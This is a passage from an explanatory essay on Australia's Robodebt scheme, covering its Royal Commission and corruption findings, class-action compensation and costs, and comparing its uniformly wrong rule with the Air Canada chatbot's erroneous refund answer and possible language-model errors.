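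The Royal Commission found fault with ministers as well as officials. It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the earlier legal warning had disappeared. It also referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

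Only people who registered in time can share in the latest compensation. About 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People who paid money towards an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Some who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Those who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment. So can people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

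Robodebt was meant to save money but lost a great deal. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put the cost to the government at A$565 million, before the second settlement.

### Wrong answers compared with wrong rules

| | Air Canada | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | A statement of the refund policy | The rule for establishing a debt |
| Who brought it to light | One passenger with a screenshot | Lawyers, recipients, journalists, academics and tribunals |
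| Time until the organisation admitted it | Three months | More than four years |
| Who paid | The airline | The government, and so taxpayers |

A customer could not have predicted either outcome. Someone who knew Robodebt's code could have worked out every debt in advance, but someone who went by the law and the woman's payslips would have predicted that she owed nothing. Moffatt had two contradictory statements of the policy and no way to tell which one the airline would follow.

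Robodebt's uniformity did help once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful. Every affected debt relied on the same calculation, so the government could look for all of them, not only those of people who had complained. It had refunded A$708 million by the time the parties settled in November 2020. Working out who was owed what still took a long time, because some debts relied only partly on averaging and staff had recalculated others from payslips. The second settlement sets aside up to A$60 million for administration.

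If a script caused the Air Canada error, the airline could have searched its chat logs for the same sentence and found the other passengers who received it. The decision doesn't mention a search. If a language model caused it, the error could have been as irregular as Vivint's missing customer surveys, worded differently each time, and the airline would have had to check the conversations one by one.

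An irregular error may still do less damage than a rule that is wrong in every case it covers, because such a rule can harm far more people before anyone corrects it. Robodebt's rule ran for four years after lawyers had questioned it. If a model had handled the Australian cases and wrongly relied on averaging in 5% of the 433,000 that led to unlawful debts, about 21,650 people would have received a false demand. That would still be a scandal, and those people would have been much harder to find.

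The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations aimed at shortening that delay. It wanted agencies to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and to give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions, a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, and a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. Publishing the rule would probably have done the most to expose Robodebt early, since Whiteford needed only a description of averaging to see what was wrong with it. A fixed procedure is also much easier to publish than a model's judgement, because a government can release ten lines of code that anyone with payslips and a calculator can check.
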